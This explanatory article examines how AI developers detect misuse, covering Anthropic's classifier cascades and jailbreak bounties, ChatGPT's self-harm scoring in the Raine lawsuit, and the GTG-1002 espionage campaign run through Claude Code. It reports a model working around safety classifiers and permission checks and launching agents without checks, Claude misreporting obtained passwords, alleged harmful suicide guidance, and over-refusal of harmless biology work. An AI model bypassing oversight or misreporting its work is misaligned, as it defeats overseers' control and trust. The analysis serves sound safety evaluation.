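Positive scores suggest that an exchange is harmful, and negative scores suggest that it is harmless. Suppose the threshold is 0, the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3. The combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, which is below the threshold, so Claude continues. If the classifier had given it 1, the combined score would be 1.55 and the system would stop the answer.

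Developers call this arrangement a cascade. A high score at the first stage leads only to another check, so the probe can flag far more harmless traffic than a filter that refuses requests directly. The probe needs little extra computation because it uses activations Claude has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

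A single alarming word could give the probe a misleadingly high score, so the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time during training, and the system keeps a running average in use. They also found that the probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two separate classifiers.

The paper compares this system with three others, including a rebuilt version of the 2025 design. A "serious weakness" in the table is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

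| System | Cost of the filter (rebuilt 2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attack queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier that examines the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two separate classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

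The cascade of two classifiers was about as strong as the single exchange classifier and refused about as often, but used less than a fifth as much computation. The probe reduced this further, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break than the 2025 design. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, there would be about a 15% chance that no more than one of the 14 serious weaknesses found across both would be in the new one. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half the questions between the two campaigns.

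A bounty programme can also miss attacks that more determined people would find. No participant found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions past the cascade of two classifiers. But Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### What 0.38% and 0.05% measure

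All the figures for attack success, refusals and cost come from system-level evaluation over thousands of exchanges, and they depend on how Anthropic counts.

The best-known figure, 0.38%, is the increase in the refusal rate caused by the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic measured an increase of 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later incorrectly called 0.38% the earlier system's refusal rate on production traffic. That rate would also include requests that Claude refused without the classifiers.

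Anthropic said the increase was not statistically significant, but the classifiers may still have caused extra refusals. Suppose Claude refused 1% of conversations without them and 1.38% with them. With two separate samples of 5,000 conversations, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.4 percentage points, so a real increase of that size could easily fail to reach significance. If Anthropic used the same conversations both times, the classifiers probably caused most of the 19 extra refusals, because adding a filter cannot make Claude refuse less.

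The new filter, running in shadow mode, flagged 0.05% of queries in traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. Anthropic describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, although some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the filter wrongly flagged at most about 0.05% of harmless queries.

In one million harmless requests, a rate of 0.38% would mean 3,800 extra refusals, and 0.05% would mean 500. The new system, which has the lower rate, would send about 55,000 of those requests to its second stage and release the rest. If the traffic also included 100 attacks and the filter stopped 95 of them, about five in six of its blocks would still be mistakes, for the same reason as in the invented example of 10,000 answers.

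Anthropic calls the change from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% drop, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the older one counts conversations and the newer one counts queries. If each conversation had ten queries and the filter flagged 0.05% of them independently, about 0.5% of conversations would contain a flag. Cunningham and colleagues' table offers a closer comparison, although the systems protected different models. It shows a fall from 0.073% to 0.050%, or about 32%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

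The false positive rate also depends on the range of forbidden subjects. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, the rate on production traffic was about 1.74%.

Some users can also face a much higher refusal rate than the average. Sharma and colleagues found that the 2025 classifiers caused a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions. Suppose 10,000 of a million harmless requests concerned chemistry, and all 500 refusals were among them. The overall refusal rate would still be 0.05%, but the rate for chemistry requests would be 5%.

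### Choosing a threshold

If a classifier's score is an accurate probability of harm, an operator can calculate the threshold from the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Blocking is worthwhile when the probability is above this value:

threshold = cost of a wrongful block ÷ (cost of a wrongful block + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold for blocking a request is a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%, that it is an attack. Most requests just above that threshold would be harmless, and the operator would accept blocking them to catch the attacks.

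Nobody can reliably quantify the harm of helping someone make a weapon, so Sharma and colleagues set limits on false positives instead. They tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers, then chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit allowed the classifiers to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT logs.

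In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) show what an operator gains and loses by moving the threshold of another guardrail. They tested Jev, a model that returns a probability in answer to a question the developer sets, as a guardrail for a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The test had 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. Many of the harmless prompts contained words such as "choke" or "suicide" that might set off a filter.

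The researchers compared an input gate, which blocked every prompt that scored at or above a single threshold, with a tiered gate, which blocked high-scoring prompts and passed low-scoring ones. For prompts in between, the tiered gate let the language model answer, and Jev checked the answer before release.

| Setting | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Prompts needing an answer check |
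|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 73.2% | 1.2% | None |
| Input gate, threshold 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% | None |
| Input gate, threshold 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | None |
| Tiered gate, answer check from 0.30 to 0.90 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Tiered gate, answer check from 0.60 to 0.80 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

Raising the input gate's threshold from 0.50 to 0.765 reduced the number of harmless prompts refused from 27 to 10, but increased the number of harmful prompts answered from 17 to about 33. The operator would have to decide whether refusing 17 fewer harmless prompts was worth answering about 16 more harmful ones.

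With a threshold of 0.765, the input gate refused the same share of harmless prompts as the first version of the more complex tiered gate and answered fewer harmful ones. Adjusting the tiered gate's thresholds gave it a small lead. This comparison is fairer than one using the input gate with a threshold of 0.50, because both designs refuse 4% of the harmless prompts. At 0.50, the input gate refused far more harmless prompts than the first tiered gate.

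Even that lead may not hold on new prompts, because the researchers chose and tested those thresholds on the same data. In a second test, they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts, with a limit of refusing 10% of the harmless ones, and tested them on the rest. Both designs answered 2.8% of the harmful prompts and refused 14% of the harmless ones, and the best tiered gate did not use the answer check. The test included only 100 harmless prompts, so the 14% has a margin of error of about 7 points.

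Jev checked each answer without the question, like the output classifier in Anthropic's 2025 design. This check could allow an answer when the prompt had been wrongly flagged. For example, the input gate blocked "What is suicide?", but the tiered gate allowed the answer. But when one of the researchers reviewed the 13 answers that the check blocked, they judged six safe.

Jev's 10.8% and Anthropic's 0.05% do not show which guardrail is better, because Cognetti and Krishnamachari used harmless prompts that they expected to cause trouble, while Anthropic measured ordinary traffic. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's harmful prompts were also plain requests, without the disguises that Anthropic's attackers used. The two researchers checked 40 of the unprotected model's answers to harmful prompts and found that six were harmless.

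### Sending flagged requests to another model

A system can send a flagged request to a different model instead of refusing it. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is more capable in biology and cybersecurity than the company's earlier public models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, and that a less capable model normally answers the ones they flag. By September 2026, that model was Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered.

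Wrongly flagging a request does less harm when the user gets a substitute answer instead of a refusal, so the operator can justify a lower threshold. In the earlier calculation, if a substitute answer were a fifth as bad for a legitimate user as a refusal, the threshold would drop from 1% to about 0.2%. The filter would then flag more harmless requests, but an evaluator who counted only refusals would miss this because many users would be getting weaker answers instead.

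Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this was deliberate, because the company thought the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The blocked queries included a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless but close to the forbidden area. In August, after consulting experts, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier.

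In Anthropic's own tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. That percentage does not show how many requests still go to the weaker model, because a fall from 80% of biology requests to 12% and a fall from 10% to 1.5% are both reductions of 85%. Anthropic still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and does not recommend Fable for professional biology research.

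Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a safety-testing report published in September, describes a wider safety margin for cybersecurity. It reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but defines them as uses the classifier is "not intended to block", so a harmless request that Anthropic deliberately blocks as part of the safety margin may not count. The August post did count such requests as false positives, so the error rate depends on how the evaluators define an error, as it did with Uber's guardrail.

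Anthropic also offers the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations, with fewer restrictions. The two-stage design is also still in use. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, describes Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards as a probe on all traffic followed by a trained classifier.

The classifiers for Fable also examine files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a document can trigger a fallback even if the user's question is harmless. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's monitoring found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. The classifiers could not have flagged the cases in which the model worked around them. Anthropic says all these cases, together with very rare ones in which the model started other agents without permission checks, made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

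### Tests by outsiders

A sceptic could object that Anthropic wrote the rules, trained the classifiers, chose the test questions, built the graders and published the results. It has a commercial interest in a low refusal rate and in showing that its most capable models are safe to sell. Anthropic acknowledges that it ran most of its Fable 5.1 evaluations in-house.

Outsiders carried out many of the attacks and had a financial incentive to succeed. British and American government institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system. Anthropic has published unfavourable results, including the universal jailbreaks and the prototype's 44% refusal rate. But outsiders cannot check the 0.05% figure in a comparable way, because only Anthropic has the production traffic.

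Independent scientists have encountered the filters while testing models for other purposes. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, scored Fable 5 both with refusals counted as wrong answers and with the refused questions sent to Opus 5. The comparison showed that the refusals were overwhelmingly on questions about biological molecules, the area where a weapons filter has the most difficulty separating harmless questions from dangerous ones.

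*BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences for danger and found many refusals of harmless material. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins and 37 of 100 harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused 71 stand-ins and 18 harmless sequences, while Haiku 4.5 refused none of either. These rates apply to a specialised task that resembles dangerous work, so they do not contradict a rate of 0.05% in ordinary traffic. They also do not measure the classifiers alone, because some refusals may come from the model's own training. To separate the two, an outside tester would need a record of which requests the classifiers flagged.

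## ChatGPT and users at risk of suicide: flagged messages and whole conversations

Signs that someone is at risk of suicide can build up over many messages, few of which would be alarming alone. Software that scores each message can record those signs without anyone acting on them. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit that OpenAI contests, the parents of an American teenager allege that this happened with ChatGPT.

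### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. The *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the family's law firm, gives the family's account. All its claims about ChatGPT's part in the death are allegations.

Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his mental health. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt, and kept him talking. His parents are suing for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. They want damages and changes to the service. The Los Angeles Times (2025) lists these changes as mandatory age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations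 about suicide methods.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software gave every message and uploaded image a probability score for self-harm.

| Allegation | Figure |
|---|---|
| Messages that the software flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages with a score above 50% | 181 |
| Flagged messages with a score above 90% | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2 or 3 |
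| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | More than 20 |
| Conversations that OpenAI's systems stopped | None |

More than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or less, so most were weak evidence individually. Together they were much stronger. If the scores were accurate probabilities, at least about 100 of the 181 higher-scoring messages would be expected to concern self-harm:

158 × 0.50 + 23 × 0.90 = 99.7

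The complaint also alleges that a photograph Adam uploaded on the day he died scored 0%, although his earlier messages made its meaning clear.

The family blames both OpenAI's software and its instructions to the model. The complaint alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI dropped a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm. OpenAI allegedly gave it new instructions to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation".

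### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. It argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also cited messages in which Adam described recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors dating from several years before he used ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, in the weeks before he died.

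OpenAI attributed the harm partly to Adam's "failure to heed warnings" and to other people's failure to respond to his distress, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a news story on the site 1001rss. OpenAI argued that he had tried to get around ChatGPT's safeguards and had broken its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", PC Gamer reported.

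OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

The counts of more than 100 referrals to help and 377 flagged messages could both be accurate, but they don't show how ChatGPT responded at the most dangerous moments. To find out, a reviewer would have to read the messages in order and check whether any answer that recommended a helpline also contained something harmful.

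The case is still at an early stage. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that *Raine* be coordinated with similar lawsuits against OpenAI. There are 13 cases according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), and 12 according to other reports. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

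Product liability law does not cover services, and it is unsettled whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), but a court hearing a similar case against Character AI treated that company's chatbot as a product.

The number of cases is still growing. Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Four individuals or families sued the same day, and the advocacy group behind their suits expects those suits to join the coordinated cases.

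### Three rules for acting on scores

A high score leads to action only if a rule connects the two, and OpenAI had such a rule for single answers. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which OpenAI published on the day the Raines sued, explains that ChatGPT automatically blocks an answer if a classifier finds that it goes against the model's safety training. OpenAI admitted that the classifiers sometimes let through answers they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated how serious the content was.

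To act on a pattern, developers also have to decide which scores count, how many are enough, and over what period. The thresholds in the rules below are invented.

| Rule | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|
| One message scores above 0.90 | A student quotes a character in a play | Someone who only hints at their intentions |
| Five messages score above 0.50 within seven days | A nurse or novelist asks about suicide for work | Someone who writes one clear message and stops |
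| The weekly number of flagged messages at least doubles over eight weeks | Someone starts using ChatGPT more for everything | Someone whose messages are frequent from the start |

The complaint's figures would have met all three rules. Twenty-three messages scored above 90%. The 181 messages that scored above 50% averaged more than five a week over the 32 weeks from September to April, so at least one week must have had six or more. The weekly number of flagged messages rose about sevenfold between December and April.

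But it is easy to write a rule that catches a known case. To find out how many other people the rule would flag, developers would have to run it on past conversations and have reviewers check a sample of the results.

Whether developers detect a trend can also depend on whether they track the number of messages about self-harm or their share of all messages. The complaint alleges that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, while messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. If "a few dozen" means 30 to 40, his total use grew roughly eight to ten times, so the share of his messages about self-harm may have hardly changed. Tracking the number would have caught the increase that tracking the share could have missed, but it would also flag many people whose use of ChatGPT had simply grown.

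The best threshold also depends on the action. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so a single moderate score could be enough. Telling a parent or sending the police to someone's home would need much stronger evidence.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

In the same August 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges. As a conversation grew, it wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly recommend a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules.

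The Raines treat this as an admission that OpenAI kept a known fault from the public. OpenAI wrote only that it had learned of the problem over time.

Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards did not weaken. If each answer independently had a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, a conversation with 300 answers would have a 26% chance of containing at least one unsafe answer. If the chance rises as the conversation continues, the total risk is higher still.

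Single-question tests cannot detect this weakness. The complaint cites OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, its August 2025 model, to argue that OpenAI had tested the previous model, GPT-4o, mainly with single questions. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in those tests but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The second set of tests may have used harder questions, so conversation length might not explain the whole difference.

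### Estimating how many users are at risk

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent.

By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the October share still applied, about 1.35 million people a week would have had such conversations.

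OpenAI based its estimates on production traffic. The company wrote detailed descriptions of the signs it was looking for, asked outside mental health experts to review them, and used software to flag matching conversations. It calls the results an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve.

The main difficulty in counting the users who show signs of suicidal planning is that they are rare. A random sample of 10,000 users would contain only about 15, so OpenAI's analysts need software to search far more conversations than they could read themselves. But even a tiny false positive rate can then distort the count. In this invented example, the software catches 80% of the users who show these signs and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

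| | Signs of planning | No signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 999 | 2,199 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 997,501 | 997,801 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The software flags 0.22% of users, although the true share is 0.15%. Analysts who knew both error rates exactly could correct the estimate with the Rogan–Gladen formula, as they would for an LLM judge. If they knew only that the false positive rate was between 0.05% and 0.15%, the corrected share could be from 0.09% to 0.21%. To measure the false positive rate that precisely, reviewers would have to check about 15,000 users who showed no signs.

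OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It did not publish its software's error rates or a margin of error for the 0.15%.

A high accuracy figure for such software can be misleading. The complaint cites OpenAI documentation stating that the company's moderation software can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. But if 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, software that never flagged anything would classify 99.95% of messages correctly.

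A weekly share doesn't measure how many people are affected in a year, either. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs every week, and almost 8% if they were different people each week. The estimate also leaves out anyone who is at risk but never mentions it to ChatGPT.

### Results before and after the October update

OpenAI measured the effect of an update to GPT-5 in several ways. The results below cover only suicide and self-harm.

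| Method | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from production traffic | After new safeguards and the updated model, compared with the August version of GPT-5 | 65% fewer answers that fell short of OpenAI's standards |
| Clinicians' ratings of 630 answers in difficult conversations | Updated GPT-5 and GPT-4o | 52% fewer undesired answers |
| Automatic scoring of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | Updated GPT-5 and the previous GPT-5 | Compliance rose from 77% to 91% |
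| A separate set of difficult long conversations | No earlier figure in the announcement | More than 95% reliability |

As the score on the difficult conversations rose from 77% to 91%, the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%, or by about 61%. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so 9% is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. The 65% reduction describes real traffic, but OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after, so outsiders cannot tell how often answers still fall short.

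The long-conversation result is hard to interpret because the announcement does not define "reliability". It could mean the share of individual answers that were safe or the share of conversations with no unsafe answer. If each answer independently had a 95% chance of being safe, only about 36% of conversations with 20 answers would be safe throughout. The 95% figure also doesn't show that GPT-5 does better in long conversations than in short ones, because the 91% figure comes from a different test.

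Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether an answer was good between 71% and 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since two clinicians who each approved 80% of the answers at random would agree on 68% of them. OpenAI describes the agreement as "fair", but some apparent failures may be answers on which experts differ.

### Parental alerts, trusted contacts and notes between chats

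OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI also announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

For adults, OpenAI began to introduce an optional alert in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

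1. A user nominates another adult, who has to accept within a week.
2. If software detects that the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact and suggests ways to start the conversation.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the situation, usually aiming to finish in under an hour.
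4. If the team agrees that there may be a serious concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message asking them to check in, without any details of the chat.

The number of reviewers limits how sensitive the software can be. If it flagged one in 10,000 of 900 million weekly users, and each review took ten minutes, OpenAI would need about 375 full-time reviewers. It may need far fewer, because only people who have nominated a contact can set off this kind of alert.

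The announcement does not describe OpenAI notifying emergency services directly. ChatGPT encourages users to contact those services or a crisis helpline themselves. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might tell the police about an imminent threat to other people, but that it was not referring self-harm cases to them, to respect users' privacy.

A week after the Trusted Contact launch, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described a way for ChatGPT to use context from earlier chats. A specially trained model writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. If someone wrote about suicide one day and asked an ambiguous question in a new chat the next, ChatGPT could take the first conversation into account.

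OpenAI reports that its safety updates improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm tests by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across several conversations, but again does not give the starting rates. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes, which could affect how ChatGPT responds in later chats.

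All these results come from OpenAI's own tests, and its announcements of the new measures cite no independent test of whether the alerts reach the right people in time. Before the changes, the research organisation RAND tested ChatGPT and two other chatbots and found that they generally avoided answering the most dangerous questions about suicide but were inconsistent on less extreme ones (Fortune, 2025). To test the newer measures, outside researchers would need to simulate conversations lasting days or weeks and have some way to see which ones led to an alert.

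### Privacy and the duty to act

More recent deaths have led to lawsuits over whether OpenAI should warn families. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. His parents allege that 23 days earlier he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that OpenAI did not alert them or the authorities, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). The family argues that OpenAI was technically able to flag the conversations. Parental alerts already existed, but only parents who have linked their accounts receive them. OpenAI launched Trusted Contact two weeks after his death, but it is only for adults.

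The argument for a duty to act is strongest when the evidence is clear and only the company has it, since a parent cannot respond to messages they have never seen. But in the invented example above, nearly half of the people the software flagged showed no signs of suicidal planning. A legal duty to alert someone after every flag would expose many of them to unnecessary intrusion. A duty to have a person review serious flags would cause fewer false alarms, but more staff would read private conversations.

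Reading conversations as a whole also creates a privacy risk. A collection of scores and notes can reveal a person's mental health more clearly than any one message. People may confide in a chatbot because they expect nobody else to find out, and some might stop if they thought it could alert their family. They would then lose any encouragement it gave them to seek help. An alert could also put a teenager in more danger if a parent was causing the distress.

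OpenAI lets adults decide whether to have a trusted contact and who it should be, and they can remove that person at any time. The contact receives no transcript, but anyone who uses the feature must still accept that software will examine their conversations and that staff may review what it finds. If someone never signs up, no trusted contact is alerted, however serious their situation.

A company could reduce the intrusion by keeping only the date and score of each flagged message and deleting these records after three months. The records would be enough to apply all three rules, but reviewers would need the text of the messages to distinguish a nurse asking questions for work from someone planning to end their life.

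## An espionage campaign using Claude: misuse visible across requests and accounts

People who misuse an AI system can spread their activity across many messages and several accounts, so investigators may have to examine the accounts together to notice anything wrong. Anthropic faced this problem in September 2025, when it found a group of hackers using Claude to break into other organisations' computers.

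### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it on 13 November. A group that the company called GTG-1002 was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest account.

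Anthropic stated with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but its report gives no evidence for this attribution.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, making perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, which human hackers could not have matched. The first version of Anthropic's shorter announcement gave the rate as thousands per second, and the company corrected it a day later.

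The percentage depends on how one measures work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, so the person contributed 3% or 4% of the total time. But a person may need only a minute to make a decision that matters more than hours of automated work.

Claude also made mistakes that hindered the group. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

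According to Anthropic, each request looked legitimate on its own, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, investigators used Claude to help analyse the data, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It did not say when the campaign had started, so outsiders cannot tell how long it went unnoticed.

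### Criticism of the evidence

Other security researchers could not check most of these claims. Reports on cyberattacks often include indicators of compromise, traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or the tools they used, so that other organisations can search their own systems for them. Anthropic's report contained none, so defenders could not tell whether they too had been victims, as *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out.

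CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the same complaint and added that existing tools could do what Anthropic described. Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs that would verify the campaign, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. The news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information but received no answer, according to Digitpatrox.

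Anthropic had written that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source software, so Beaumont's point about existing tools does not contradict its account. Anthropic's main claim was about how much of the work Claude did. The lack of evidence for that claim is a more serious problem, because only Anthropic has the full record of Claude's work. Indicators of compromise would have helped possible victims but would not have shown how much of the work a person or a model did. An outside auditor would need access to the logs, as METR had for its review of OpenAI's agents.

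Anthropic did publish indicators for many of the cases in its next threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which appeared ten months later.

### How weak evidence adds up

Many requests can provide strong evidence even if each one is almost meaningless. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and that an attacker is 1.2 times as likely as an ordinary user to send a certain kind of request. If the requests are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by 1.2:

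final odds = starting odds × 1.2^(number of requests)

The starting odds are 1 to 99,999. Forty requests multiply them by about 1,470, which gives odds of 1,470 to 99,999, or a probability of about 1.4%.

| Requests from one user | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.001% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.006% |
| 20 | 38 | 0.04% |
| 40 | 1,470 | 1.4% |
| 60 | 56,300 | 36% |
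| 80 | 2.16 million | 96% |

A probability of 1.4% justifies a human review but not a ban. Of a thousand accounts with this much evidence against them, about 14 would belong to attackers and 986 to ordinary users. A reviewer who examined these accounts would still find attackers more than 1,400 times as often as one who picked accounts at random.

The calculation also has to include evidence in the user's favour. If the same person sent another 40 requests, and an attacker would be only five-sixths as likely as an ordinary user to send each one, the odds would return to their starting value. An investigator who counted only the suspicious requests would eventually find enough to accuse almost any busy user.

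Forty requests are much weaker evidence if they are not independent. A security engineer testing her employer's network might send 40 similar requests just by doing her job, like the nurse who asks about drug doses all day. If the first request multiplied the odds that she was an attacker by 1.2 and each later one multiplied them by only 1.02, all 40 would multiply them by about 2.6. The probability that she was an attacker would then be about 0.003%, roughly 550 times lower than if the requests were independent.

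Requests can also be more suspicious together than separately. A 300-word request for marketing text may be ordinary, but 200 unconnected people are unlikely to send the same 300 words. Investigators would miss this if they scored each request separately and multiplied the results.

Dividing the work between accounts also hides evidence. If the 80 requests in the table came from eight accounts, the probability of misuse would be only 0.006% for each account. If investigators established that one person controlled all eight, they could combine the evidence, and the probability would rise to 96%.

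They could also make the opposite mistake and treat several people as one. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an account that turned out to be a reseller's relay for requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Adding up the evidence for that account would have combined all these customers' behaviour.

### Clio: grouping similar conversations

People cannot compare millions of conversations by reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that Anthropic had built to do this with language models. It works in five steps:

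1. A model extracts features from each conversation, such as the task that the user wanted help with. Software calculates simpler ones, such as the number of turns.
2. The system converts each description of a task into a list of numbers, then groups conversations with similar lists.
3. A model reads a sample of conversations from each group and writes a title and summary.
4. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad subjects such as writing to narrower ones such as writing dark comedy.
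5. Analysts explore the groups on a map, which they can colour by features such as growth or safety scores.

To remove identifying details, Clio instructs its models to omit private information from their descriptions and summaries. It discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model then checks the summaries and removes any group that still reveals something private.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It identified the broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations may be harder to sort, because people often change the subject or combine several tasks. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so Anthropic could afford to examine far more than its staff could read.

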